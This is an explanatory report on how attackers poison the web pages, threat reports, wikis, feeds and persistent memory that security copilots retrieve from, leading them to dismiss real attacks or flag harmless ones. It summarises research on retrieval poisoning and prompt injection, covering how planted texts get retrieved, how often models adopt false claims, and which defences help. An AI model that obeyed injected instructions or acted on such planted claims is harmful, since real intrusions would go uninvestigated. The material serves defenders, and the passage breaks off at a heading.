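# Poisoning the threat intelligence, documents and memory that security copilots rely on

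## What a security copilot reads and remembers, and who can write to it

A security copilot is a language-model assistant or agent that helps a security team investigate, explain or close alerts from monitoring software. The team, known as a security operations centre (SOC), watches an organisation's systems and often receives far more alerts than its analysts can read. Microsoft and Google both sell copilots that sort alerts into real attacks and false alarms.

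A model's built-in knowledge ends when its training ends, but attackers keep changing their tools and infrastructure. A copilot therefore answers largely from material it fetches when a question arises: threat intelligence (information about attackers, their methods and their infrastructure), vulnerability databases, the organisation's own procedures, and notes from earlier cases. Poisoning means placing false or misleading content in one of these sources so that a later user or model relies on it. In machine learning, the word has an older meaning, tampering with training data, which researchers have studied since the early 2010s (Xu, Zhuang et al., *LLM agents security duality*, 2026). Poisoning a copilot's sources does not change the model. The attacker only has to write something where the copilot will later look, so a defender needs to know what those places are and who can write to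 them.

### One alert, from trigger to stored note

Suppose a laptop in a company's accounts department contacts a domain registered nine days earlier, which no other machine in the company has ever contacted. Monitoring software raises an alert. New domains are worth checking because attackers often register them for a campaign, but new suppliers and event organisers register them too, so the alert alone doesn't show whether this is an attack. The steps below combine what Microsoft, Google and several researchers document separately; no single product follows all of them in this order.

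The copilot starts with lookups. Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an agent that searches the organisation's logs, refines the searches as results come in, analyses command lines, and checks domains, web addresses and file hashes against Google's threat intelligence. Technical traces linked to an attack, such as malicious domains and file hashes, are called indicators. Microsoft's Security Copilot can call outside services through plugins, for instance a reputation service that returns a score and any related malware. For the laptop, the log search may show that a browser extension opened the connection. The reputation service may return nothing for a nine-day-old domain.

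Such lookups draw on a wide range of sources. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting*, built a test for defensive agents from 23 vulnerability databases, industry reports, and intelligence platforms such as VirusTotal, AlienVault OTX and MISP. In their sample case, which resembles the laptop's, a machine makes odd requests to an unfamiliar domain, and the trail leads back to an e-mail attachment. The agent works out who is behind the activity, then what the attacker did, then how urgent it is, then how to respond, and each answer feeds the next. An early mistake about the domain therefore carries through to the severity rating and the recommended response.

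Lookups answer narrow questions. For broader ones, such as what has been written about a kind of activity, copilots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model to answer from. The stored collection of documents is called the retrieval corpus. *LLM-powered threat intelligence* (Alhuzali, 2025) describes one such system in detail. Its corpus comes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and includes descriptions of 163 attack groups and 826 pieces of software. The system splits each document into chunks of 2,000 characters and then into smaller ones of 500, because a single summary of a long file would blur its details.

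An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts about similar things get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the system converts it too and scores every chunk T against the question Q:

s(Q, T) = f(Q) · g(T)

Here f and g are the encoders for questions and chunks (often the same one), and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. For example, with two entries per vector, if the question about the laptop becomes (0.8, 0.6) and a chunk about suspicious domains becomes (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A chunk about expense claims at (0.6, −0.8) scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Real vectors have hundreds of entries or more, but the arithmetic is the same. The system keeps the chunks with the highest scores. Many systems, including Alhuzali's, also run an ordinary keyword search and merge the two rankings, which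 is called hybrid search. Alhuzali's system then takes the ten best matches and reduces them to three.

A high score shows that a chunk is about the same subject as the question, but not whether the chunk is true.

The same machinery serves the organisation's private documents. Microsoft lets customers connect wikis, response procedures and historical data to Security Copilot through a search plugin or by uploading files. To set up the search plugin, the customer specifies which index fields hold the vector, the text, and the title to display as the source. An analyst therefore sees the title as the origin of a passage, and in most document systems the author of a document chooses its title. Copilot Studio, a separate Microsoft product for building general-purpose agents, also offers connections to knowledge articles in ServiceNow, Confluence and Zendesk.

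Next the copilot assembles a prompt from the vendor's standing instructions, the alert, the lookup results, the fetched passages and any stored notes that seem to match. All of this reaches the model as text. Labels can mark where each part begins, but nothing guarantees that the model treats the parts differently.

The model then gives a verdict of malicious or benign, with an explanation. If Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent judges an alert to be false, it classifies the alert as a false positive and resolves it. If it judges the threat to be real, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. Google's *Agentic Automation* describes a similar agent whose verdict and confidence score can drive the later steps of an automated response. Microsoft points out that staff can undo any action its agents take, since they can reopen a closed alert, but an analyst needs a reason to return to an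 alert that the system has filed as harmless.

Finally, the copilot may save notes in one session and read them again in later ones, which is called persistent memory. In Microsoft's example, an analyst tells the phishing agent that messages from a certain training vendor are legitimate unless the linked page carries malware, and the agent keeps the remark and applies it in later runs. In the laptop case, a copilot with persistent memory could finish by saving a note that the new domain belongs to a payroll supplier. When the next laptop contacted the domain, the copilot would already have an explanation on file. Microsoft (2026) acknowledges in a post on guarding AI memory that the feature that lets a system learn also enlarges its attack surface. The later discussion of agent memory covers how attackers plant such notes.

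### False facts and false orders

Poisoning gives a model false information, whereas prompt injection places an instruction in the material it reads, which the model then obeys. In the earlier example of the unfamiliar domain, an attacker could poison the copilot's sources by publishing a fake technical article claiming that the domain delivers updates for a common accounting program. A copilot that accepted this claim would still be following its own instructions, but its reasoning would start from a falsehood. The attacker could instead use prompt injection by hiding text in a web page or log field that tells the copilot how to classify the alert. A copilot that complied would be taking instructions from the attacker as if they came from its operator.

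Xu and colleagues attribute prompt injection to "instruction boundary collapse", in which the system fails to separate commands from the data it is supposed to examine. Perfect separation would stop injected commands but do little against a false article that contains none. Park, Choi and Nam (2026) make this distinction in *Poisoned Playbooks*, where the security write-ups planted in their experiments corrupt the evidence the agent retrieves without changing the prompt's instructions.

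One document can contain both a false claim and an instruction to the model. The claim supplies a plausible reason for closing an alert, and the instruction tells the model to skip the check that would have exposed the claim. Removing the instruction leaves the claim in the corpus, so a clean result from an injection filter is little evidence that a document is accurate.

### What the attacker wants from the verdict

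An attacker who poisons a copilot's sources may want it to judge a real attack harmless. If the laptop's new domain controls malware on the machine, a planted description of the domain as an update service prevents an investigation. Automation suits this aim best, because in a workflow like Microsoft's, a benign verdict is the one that closes an alert without human review.

The attacker may instead want the copilot to judge something harmless as an attack. Getting a supplier's genuine domain listed as malicious can cause the copilot to recommend blocking it, which interrupts the business and occupies analysts. If false alarms happen often enough, the team may also learn to ignore a whole class of warnings. The damage is easier to notice because the supplier will complain, but an automated response may act before a person does.

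An attacker can also misdirect the copilot, so that it recognises an attack but investigates the wrong thing. For example, it might attribute the traffic to a nuisance program and recommend cleaning the browser while the intruder's stolen password still works.

The experiments by Park and colleagues give some idea of how these outcomes look in practice, though their agents solved hacking exercises rather than triaging alerts. In nine exercises that they compared across models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, they recorded four false negatives, in which the agent dismissed a real vulnerability; three cases of target deflection, in which it pursued something else; and two cases of corrupted reasoning. They arranged these tests so that no other write-up competed with the planted one. They did not set out to make a harmless target look dangerous, so their data provide less evidence for that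 aim.

### The two conditions for a retrieval poison

An attack through a retrieval corpus works only if the planted text meets two conditions, which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) formulated in *PoisonedRAG*, the paper that began most of the later research. The retrieval condition is that the search fetches the text for the question the attacker is targeting. The generation condition is that the text, once in the prompt, leads the model to the answer the attacker wants.

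A poisoned text has to come up in the search and also lead the model to the false answer, and these aims can conflict. A text that repeats the question will match it but gives the model no information, while a persuasive false passage may use words too far from the question to come up in the search. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one to match the search and one to carry the false answer. In their "black-box" setting, the attacker could neither see nor query the search component, and the first part was the expected question itself.

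They tested the method on Natural Questions, a question set with a corpus of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. For each of 100 target questions they added five planted texts, and the system fetched the five best-matching passages for the model. With Google's PaLM 2, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. Across the eight models they tried on this corpus, the rate ranged from 88% to 97%. With PaLM 2 on two larger corpora, of about 5.2 and 8.8 million passages, it was 99% and 91%. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared in the output, and a check by hand gave similar results.

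Their comparisons test each condition separately. The search always returned texts containing only the question, but these succeeded in just 3% of cases. Texts that gave the model an order instead of a false fact succeeded in 62%. Without the part aimed at the search, the false passages made up only about half of what the system fetched, and success fell to 69%. On one of the larger corpora, however, the same kind of passage came up almost every time and succeeded in every case, so a plainly written falsehood on the right subject can be enough.

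The 97% comes from a test in which five planted texts competed for five places in the prompt. About 96% of the passages fetched were the attacker's, so the model mostly had nothing else to go on. Later work put a single planted text among honest ones and found that success then depends heavily on how the system searches and which model answers. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced an attack limited to one text per question. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) ran a version of it on the same Wikipedia collection. It fooled a system that searches once and then answers on 81.9% of the questions that system otherwise got right. The rate was 43.8% for an agent that could search repeatedly and 24.4% for a design that works through thousands of related passages with code. Korn cautions that the number of honest passages may explain the last result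 as much as better reasoning does. In *DenialRAG* (2026), *PoisonedRAG*'s method with a single text had an average success rate of 54.7% on four cheaper models and 42.8% on four frontier models.

Search systems also vary more than the early tests allowed for. *Confundo* (2026) argues that real systems do not index documents word for word. Splitting a page into chunks, for example, could separate the text that gets the page retrieved from the false claim. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) examined an attack that needs the system to retrieve two planted documents together, using data that included a corpus of security discussions. Pure vector search retrieved both in 38% of trials, and hybrid search in none.

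These results are not very reassuring for the laptop, because the academic tests use questions that Wikipedia answers many times over, so genuine passages outnumber the planted one. For a domain registered nine days ago, there may be no genuine passage to retrieve. The attacker chose the name, can predict that any investigation will search for it, and can publish the only page that contains it. Hybrid search probably helps the attacker here, because its keyword component ranks exact matches on rare strings highly. Park and colleagues use the term "information monopoly" for cases where the planted source is the only one available on a question. For indicators that an attacker creates, this may be normal during the first days.

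### Who can write to each source

The entry points differ mostly in how much access an attacker needs. Anyone can publish on the open web. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and most of the web has no editors. Park and colleagues describe exploit repositories, blogs and community advisories as timely but weakly curated, and needed only 30 to 60 minutes to write each false write-up. Curated catalogues are harder for an attacker to write to. Alhuzali chose ATT&CK partly because experts review its content, but acknowledges that this lowers the risk of poisoning without removing it.

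Indicator feeds, regularly updated lists that other systems load automatically, range from a single company's vetted product to communities in which any member can post. Changing internal material takes an insider or a stolen account, except that support tickets often contain text that outsiders sent by e-mail, which organisations easily overlook. Wikis also hold runbooks, the written procedures for handling a type of alert, so an edit there can alter how the copilot investigates as well as what it believes. False edits and corrections to these systems both reach the copilot after a delay. Microsoft warns users of Copilot Studio that new or changed files in SharePoint, its document-sharing service, may not reach an agent until indexing has finished.

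Memory and feedback usually have the fewest writers and the most direct effect. Microsoft's agent for phishing alerts lets an analyst with at least the agent's permissions correct a verdict and choose to turn the correction into a lesson. The analyst can preview how the agent has interpreted the correction, and an automatic check looks for feedback that is irrelevant or conflicts with earlier feedback. Once saved, the lesson counts as supporting evidence on similar alerts. Fewer people can reject a lesson, because that requires the Security Administrator role. For other agents, Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents* lists everyone with an Owner or Contributor role as able to give feedback.

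Some vendors may also pool verdicts, so that one customer's decisions affect another's alerts. Customers have to ask whether their vendor does this. Microsoft's *Manage Security Copilot agents* distinguishes feedback for the agent, which enters its memory, from feedback to Microsoft's developers, which does not. That distinction doesn't show what a vendor later builds from the feedback it collects.

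The table lists a typical arrangement, drawn partly from the documentation above and partly from common practice. Anyone copying it should replace each entry with what is true of their own system and write "unknown" where nobody knows. Trust tiers and access controls depend on the finished inventory.

| Source | Who can write | Does anyone review it? | How soon it reaches the copilot | How long it stays |
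|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web | Anyone | Usually nobody before publication | At the next web search, or the next crawl if the copilot keeps copies | Until the publisher removes the page; stored copies last until someone deletes them |
| Exploit repositories and advisories | Anyone with an account on a code-hosting site; vendors and editors for formal advisories | Editors check curated databases; often nobody tests the code or write-ups | At once with live search; otherwise at the next import | Indefinitely, since copies outlive a deleted original |
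| Indicator feeds | The operator; in sharing communities, any member | Varies by feed; ask the operator | At the next scheduled update, often within hours | Until the entry expires, if the feed sets an expiry date |
| Internal wiki and tickets | Most staff, contractors and connected software; outsiders whose e-mails become tickets | Seldom, except for runbooks with a named owner | After the next indexing run | Until someone corrects the text and the index catches up |
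| Agent memory | The agent, from whatever it read during a session | Often nobody, unless an administrator opens the memory | At the next session or run | Until someone deletes the note or an expiry rule removes it |
| Analysts' feedback | Users whom an administrator has authorised | Sometimes an automatic check and a preview; an administrator can reject it later | At the next similar alert | Until someone rejects or deletes the lesson |
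| Vendor-pooled verdicts | Analysts at other customers; the vendor's staff and models | The vendor, by rules the customer may not see | When the vendor updates its shared data or model | Usually unknown to the customer; ask the vendor |

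## Judging which false claims the model will believe

An inventory of who can write to each source shows where a false claim could enter, but a copilot doesn't accept every false claim it reads. A June 2026 study by Park and colleagues is the most direct attempt so far to find out which ones it accepts. The study also gives defenders a question to ask about any sentence in a threat report: what could this copilot use to discover that the sentence is false?

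### How the experiments worked

The researchers ran an agent on 11 real vulnerabilities and 11 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises built around a deliberately flawed program. The agent could search 8,651 security write-ups using combined keyword and vector search. The researchers planted one false write-up for each target. They took the challenges from Dreamhack, a Korean training site, because most discussion of them is in Korean and little English material would contradict a planted text.

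In some runs, the researchers gave the agent the false write-up together with the program's source code, to test whether the model believes the claim once it has read it. In others, they placed the write-up in the collection and left the agent to search, use its tools and solve the task, sometimes removing correct write-ups so that only the false one remained. Most runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. The researchers checked selected results on OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro.

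A run counted as an adoption if the agent's strategy depended on a claim found only in the planted write-up. This is stricter than checking the output for the attacker's answer, as the *PoisonedRAG* experiments did. In the successful full runs, the false write-up ranked at or near the top of the search results. When an attack failed, the agent had often found and read the claim but rejected it.

### Three levels of claim

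Park and colleagues sort claims by what the agent could use to refute them. The agent can draw on the material in front of it, such as source code or configuration files, and on what the model learned in training.

At level 1, the agent can confirm or refute the claim using the material it has. For example, if a write-up says that a program strips quotation marks from its input and the agent has the source code, it can read the code to check.

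At level 2, the model can't tell from the material alone whether the claim is true, but it knows enough about the subject to judge reliably. For example, a write-up might describe a well-known vulnerability as harmless on default settings, when the model has learned from many sources that it is not.

At level 3, neither resource is enough. In the experiments, level 3 claims were mostly about runtime behaviour, meaning what a library, browser or server does when it runs, which can depend on its exact version and settings.

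The researchers also write this as a formula that takes the claim, the material and the model's knowledge as inputs. If the material can confirm or refute the claim, the level is 1. If it can't, but the model's knowledge supports a reliable judgement, the level is 2. Otherwise the level is 3. The level doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, so a completely accurate report can be full of level 3 claims. Because the material is an input, a claim can move from level 3 to level 1 when an administrator connects the copilot to the company's device inventory.

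In the exercises, agents adopted almost no level 1 claims and almost all level 3 claims, while the result at level 2 depended on the model. The contrast was sharpest for the real vulnerabilities, which the researchers tested on Opus 4.6. Most of the false write-ups claimed that some built-in protection made the vulnerability hard to exploit. The adoption rate was 0% for three well-documented vulnerabilities (Log4Shell, Spring4Shell and one in the Jenkins build server) and 100% for seven that became public after the model's training data ended, in products such as SharePoint, Oracle E-Business Suite and OpenSSL. Severity doesn't explain the difference, since all ten score between 8.8 and 10 on the standard ten-point scale.

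The results were different for an eighth recent vulnerability, in the Redis database. An older model accepted the false claim, which described a safeguard in the component that runs users' scripts. Opus 4.6 rejected it, citing specific knowledge of how Redis isolates those scripts. The vulnerability was too new for Opus 4.6 to have learned about it, but the model had learned about Redis itself.

The same thing happens outside security. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a test in which a model judged 800 machine-written false claims about eight events that happened after its training data ended, and gave its basis for each verdict. Of the 240 claims in the final selection, the model could refute 122 from general knowledge and had no basis for judging 108. The researchers chose the sample partly for balance, so these numbers don't show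 how common each type is. But both types occurred for the same events, so the date of an event doesn't fix the level of every claim about it.

### Information monopoly and the first days

At level 3, the only remaining protection is another source that contradicts the claim, and an information monopoly removes it. Park and colleagues report that agents consistently adopted runtime-dependent claims when the planted write-up was the only source, did so less often when some competing evidence existed, and never did when strong counter-evidence was available. Agents are therefore most exposed in the first days after a vulnerability becomes public, when vendors may not have published guidance or a patch, few outsiders have tested anyone's claims, and no model has trained on the discussion.

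Even when a planted page is the only one on its topic, the search engine still has to find it. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, invented 56 topics on which almost nothing existed online, published one web page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The assistants used or at least linked to the planted page in 31% of 504 responses. On a domain more than six years old, the rate ranged from 38% to 78% depending on the assistant. On new domains whose pages the researchers submitted to Google by hand, it ranged from 14% to 43%. Unsubmitted pages on new domains never appeared.

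False claims attached to breaking news had the best odds of appearing in a response, about 3.6 times the average across the five kinds of topic tested. Claims about invented terms, the closest match to an attacker's new domain name, had about average odds. Sceptically worded questions lowered the success rate only slightly, and 73% of the responses that used or cited the planted content gave no warning about it. However, a claim can appear in a response without the model adopting it, and the tests used assistants for the general public, questioned 25 days after the pages went up.

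In that experiment, Google took up to 48 hours to index the pages, so a copilot that relies on web search may not find an attacker's pages about a new disclosure for the first day or two. An attacker who chooses a domain name can avoid this delay by publishing the explanatory page before using the domain. The laptop's domain was nine days old, so the attacker had at least nine days to do this.

### Telling the model to check

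The first remedy Park and colleagues tested was verification prompting, which instructs the agent to separate claims it can check against available material from claims that remain unverified. They tried it on five exercises in which the false claim concerned runtime behaviour, such as how the Chrome browser interprets a page's base address. With the instruction, the adoption rate fell from 100% in all five exercises to 0% in four and about 0% in the fifth. The agent marked the claims as unsupported and went back to a strategy based on the source code.

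The result calls for caution because that source code gave the agent better evidence to use once it set the false claim aside. The researchers report no such figures for the seven recent vulnerabilities, where the public description alone could not resolve the claim. An instruction can get a model to answer that a claim is unresolved, but it can't supply the missing evidence. That answer is still useful if the workflow has a place for it. The triage system in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), for example, lets the model choose among three verdicts: malicious, benign, and needs review.

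Other tests of similar instructions found smaller benefits. In *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the model endorsed the planted claim on 34% of questions with no defence, and on 24% when the prompt told it to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious material. In some of those cases, it identified the contradiction in its written reasoning but endorsed the false claim anyway. A two-step version, which first classified the whole set of documents as safe or dangerous, lowered the rate to 10%. The first prompt also made the model refuse questions that it could have answered from the clean documents.

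In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that search repeatedly and write long reports. They generated misleading documents and kept only the 5,933 that five models with web search all judged misleading. Three of those models also ran the research agents. Even so, one such document raised the share of reports endorsing its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7% on average. Prompting the agents to treat retrieved information as unverified until they found independent support reduced the rate, but not to zero.

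The results of Zhu and colleagues limit how well the three levels can predict which claims an agent will believe. Even when the model is able to check a claim, the agent may never do so during a long task. One plausible reason is that agents condense what they read into notes, which may keep the claim but omit the reasons for doubting it. A test of a copilot should therefore plant the claim early in a complete investigation, because asking the model directly whether the claim is true will make the copilot look safer than it is.

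Many retrieval systems tell the model to answer from the documents supplied, and this standing instruction can also make errors more common. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), such an instruction raised the error rate when the documents were outdated, from 37% to 75% with a Qwen model and from 30% to 66% with a Llama model. The experiment covered only about 50 questions per model, but the wording is easy to change, and a team that writes its own copilot prompts can check for it.

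### Looking for a second source

The other remedy is multi-source retrieval, in which the agent fetches several documents on the same question and compares them. Park and colleagues found that it substantially reduced adoption of false claims when a correct competing document existed, though they give no rates. It fails under an information monopoly because a wider search returns only weaker versions of the same evidence, or nothing.

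To counter a false claim, a competing document also has to address it. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, agents received ten results per search, and it made almost no difference whether the misleading documents came first or last. Some of the false conclusions concerned methods or events that do not exist, and honest pages rarely contradict claims about things nobody has heard of. Likewise, nine genuine articles about browser extensions do not show whether one new domain belongs to a particular supplier.

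Several agreeing sources may also have a single author. Park and colleagues name this as an obvious next step for an attacker but did not test it. Yu and colleagues tested it against their own defence, which condenses documents into short claims and checks each claim for support in other documents. Only approved claims reach the model that writes the answer. This design cut the success of ordinary poisoning to 2.1% across five question sets, but it also declined 40% of questions when no poison was present. Planted documents that supported one another got past its check 70.3% of the time. Counting sources is therefore weak protection unless somebody has established that they are independent, which is part of the later work of grading them.

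Extra sources can also cause confusion without an attacker. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) identified contradictory sources as one of three main causes of failure in threat-intelligence tasks. They found this problem in about 36% of cases for general-purpose models and 26% for security agents. Much of it came from honest disagreement, such as between an old report and a newer one on the same attackers. A copilot that compares sources needs a rule for handling conflicts, or an attacker can gain simply by creating doubt.

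The surest way to avoid poison is to restrict the copilot to established, reviewed sources. This does little harm when the question is about Log4Shell, but those sources probably have nothing on a vulnerability disclosed yesterday or a domain registered nine days ago, which are the cases where an analyst most wants help. Park and colleagues conclude that no improvement in retrieval can remove this tension. They propose controlling the decision instead, so that when a plan rests mainly on one claim the agent can't verify, the system seeks more evidence or passes the matter to a person. In a SOC, one version of this rule would let the copilot use a new, unreviewed page to suggest further lookups but never as the main reason for closing an alert.

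### Weak points in the study

Park and colleagues assigned the levels for the real vulnerabilities partly from the adoption they observed, so the finding that models adopt level 3 claims is partly true by definition. A comparison by age avoids this problem, because the date of a vulnerability doesn't depend on what the agent did. Opus 4.6 accepted none of the three false claims about older, well-documented vulnerabilities and seven of the eight about recent ones. If age made no difference, all three older cases would be among the four rejections only about once in 41 tries. The acceptance rates are much less certain than the difference between them. Seven out of eight is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%, and the paper doesn't give the number of runs per case.

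One exercise shows how hard it is to assign the levels in advance. Its false claim was about how the SQLite database writes its log. All three model families adopted the claim when the researchers gave them the write-up, and it is one of the five runtime-dependent cases in the test of verification prompting. In the full run, however, the agent found code that contradicted the claim and rejected it. A claim can therefore look like level 3 only because the agent hasn't yet found the evidence against it.

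The researchers used a single agent design, and none of the models they tested tried to look up a component's exact version or probe how it behaved. They acknowledge that agents able to do this reliably could settle some of the claims now at level 3. Agent design did matter in Korn's comparison, described earlier, where an agent that searched repeatedly was fooled about half as often as a system that searched once.

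The agents were also attacking software, where claims are easier to check in some ways and harder in others than in alert triage. An attacking agent can often try an exploit and see whether it works. A copilot that contacts a suspicious server to test a claim may warn the intruder, and if it wrongly judges an alert benign, nothing visibly fails. But a copilot can consult records that no outsider can write to. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the agent starts from one alert and searches a live log system for evidence, so much of what it needs may be at level 1.

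The models these developers have released since the study have probably learned about the seven vulnerabilities, so running the same cases again would mostly test level 2. A proper replication needs new vulnerabilities each time, and nobody appears to have published one as of October 2026. The nearest defensive work, *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), studies a system that sorts network traffic by type of attack, then blocks, slows or logs it by fixed rules. That setting is useful for studying poisoning, but the paper addresses a different question from which claims a model will believe.

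### Three claims about the laptop

The levels are most useful before an incident, when a team can list the claims that would lead its copilot to close an alert and work out the level of each. Three such claims about the laptop's unfamiliar domain fall at different levels.

The first claim is "this domain is our payroll provider's update server." Training can't help here because the domain is newer than the model, and a newer model would do no better because public text seldom lists a company's suppliers. The claim is at level 1 or level 3, depending on what the copilot can open. In the system that *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* describes, the model sees whether a device is in the inventory, the role and working hours of its user, and the last 25 related events, each with its content cut to 400 characters. None of that identifies a supplier's servers. A log search would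 show that no other machine has contacted the domain, which is odd for payroll software that several people in accounts presumably use. This isn't conclusive, since suppliers sometimes release updates to a few machines first. The supplier contract or the installed program's settings would be stronger evidence. If the copilot can't read these, an analyst should ask the provider, using contact details already on file rather than those on the page that made the claim.

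Suppose instead that the copilot finds an article stating that extensions from the Chrome Web Store download their updates from the developer's own domain, so the traffic is routine. The company's logs don't show how Chrome updates extensions, but a capable model has probably learned that Google's servers deliver updates for extensions in its store, so this is a level 2 claim. A team can test this by giving the model the statement in a new session, without the article, and asking whether it is true and what the model bases its answer on, much as the misinformation researchers did. The result applies only to the model tested, so the team should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes models, and then run a full investigation with the article in place. Refuting the article removes a false explanation for the traffic but doesn't prove an attack, since an extension may contact its developer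 for other reasons.

The last claim is that the server sends every visitor the same harmless settings file. This is level 3, and a better model won't change that. Only the server's owner knows what it sends, and it can send different files to different visitors. If the copilot fetches the file from an isolated test machine, it learns what that machine received at that moment. But the analyst only needs to know what this laptop received and which programs started afterwards, and the company's own monitoring may have recorded both. If it did, the copilot can check them at level 1. Otherwise, the alert should stay open for an analyst, however confident the model is in a benign verdict. In the basic configuration in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a confidence of 0.7 is enough to close the alert, and a well-written false page alone might raise the model's confidence that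 high.

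## Screening threat reports and web pages

A well-written false page can raise a copilot's confidence only if the copilot reads it. Many of the outside pages a copilot reads are threat reports, in which security companies, government agencies and independent researchers describe an attack, the attackers, and the domains and files they used. Anyone can publish one, so an attacker can try to mislead a copilot by writing a report that answers a question the copilot is likely to look up and putting it where a search engine or import job will collect it.

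### How a false report gets in

Some copilots search the web during an investigation, and others answer from reports already loaded into the retrieval corpus. A web page can change after a reviewer approves it, so the approval covers only the version the reviewer saw. A loaded report doesn't change, but it stays in the corpus even if the publisher corrects or withdraws the original. For its checks to still apply later, a team has to save the text it checked, with the date, and have the copilot read that copy.

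How a security copilot gets outside reports depends on the vendor and the settings. With the upload and search features of Microsoft's Security Copilot, a staff member or an import job adds each report. Google's triage agent relies on Google's own threat intelligence, so Google chooses the sources. Neither arrangement needs the open web, but a product may offer web search as a separate plugin or setting. Administrators should check whether it is on, and for which agents.

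Research systems rely on outside reports more openly. *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Janku, Xiao and Caris, 2025) mentions CYLENS, a copilot that draws on a large number of threat reports, and LOCALINTEL, which combines public intelligence with an organisation's own knowledge. *RAG-H* (Ceraku, 2026) notes that such collections usually mix vendor reports, open feeds, blogs and internal investigations, and that a basic retrieval system treats them all as equally authoritative.

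There is little public evidence of attackers doing this to a copilot. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) notes that organisations rarely disclose such incidents. The closest documented cases are false claims of data breaches that criminals post on forums, which reach news sites and intelligence feeds before anyone has verified them. In January 2024, for example, the car rental company Europcar denied a claimed breach affecting 50 million users and said the data was fake. The sellers presumably wanted money rather than influence over a security team, but defenders still had to spend time on the claims.

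### Readers can't tell from the text

Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) showed early on, in *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, that a language model could write fake threat reports. They further trained the small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model on 1,000 articles from the news site Krebs on Security, 16,000 vulnerability records and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. The model then wrote reports from an opening sentence. From a true sentence about APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group, it wrote a passage that placed the group in Moscow but described some of its activities correctly. For a flaw in a WordPress quiz plugin, it named the right product but the wrong version and the wrong type of attack.

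The researchers showed generated and genuine samples to security professionals with 2 to 30 years of experience. They accepted nearly all the fakes as genuine, and professional threat hunters were as likely to believe a fake as a genuine sample. The researchers also fed the fakes to software that extracts facts from reports and stores them in a knowledge graph, a database of linked entities such as groups, malware and vulnerabilities. The graph then returned wrong answers to queries. The researchers kept all the fakes on their own machines.

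The published samples are only a few sentences long and lack much of what readers normally use to judge a source, such as the publisher and the links. A patient attacker can supply those too. Ranade and colleagues cite a campaign that Google reported in January 2021, in which government-backed attackers set up fake accounts and blog posts about software exploits. The attackers targeted human security researchers, but a copilot can also find a blog like that through a search engine.

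Later experiments give no reason to think that readers have improved, so asking analysts to read carefully is a weak control. In *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025) trained a model with 631 million parameters on one desktop computer. Security professionals who tried to separate its reports from authentic ones were right about 50% of the time, roughly the same as guessing. In a similar test in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected* (2025), annotators couldn't distinguish generated intelligence from genuine intelligence, whether or not they had a computer science background. Results for news are only slightly better. In *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora’s Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (2025), people and language models each identified fake stories with about 60% accuracy.

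### What an intake filter lets through

Systems that collect public posts and reports often begin with a filter that discards anything unrelated to security. Shafee and colleagues tested how easily irrelevant text passes such a filter, in a study revised in January 2026. For each of 11,074 genuine security tweets, a language model trained on security text, with an added scoring layer, picked out the three words that contributed most to recognising it as a security message. ChatGPT-4o then rewrote the words around them so that the text no longer concerned security. In one example, a routine software upgrade notice carries a number formatted like a vulnerability identifier.

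Researchers refined their instructions to ChatGPT-4o over five rounds, and three analysts removed texts that didn't resemble security messages. A specialised neural network classified 97% of the remaining texts as security news. ChatGPT-4o, which had written them, classified 75% as security news, and the newer GPT-5-mini 68%. For longer passages based on threat reports, the rates were similar, at 96%, 76% and 69%.

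These are false-positive rates for judging a text's topic. The models were not asked whether claims about attacks were true, so the 75% is not the rate at which ChatGPT accepts fake threat reports. Even a perfect topic filter will let in a false report about a real product, because the report is still about security.

The filter can also get worse if a team retrains it on what it has accepted. Shafee and colleagues tested this by adding 9,402 of the fakes to the training data over seven rounds, labelled as genuine security news. They measured the filter's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted items that belong) and recall (the share of items that belong and get accepted) and is 1 for a perfect filter. The score was still about 0.90 after 4,500 fakes but fell to 0.57 by the end, when the filter was missing about half of the real security messages. An attacker would have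 to keep supplying fakes, and a team that trains its filter only on curated data would avoid the problem.

Restricting intake to established publishers avoids most of this, but the team misses early warnings. Shafee and colleagues cite earlier work on Twitter that found posts about security flaws up to 148 days before the US National Vulnerability Database listed them. The typical lead is presumably much shorter.

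### Rewording a true description

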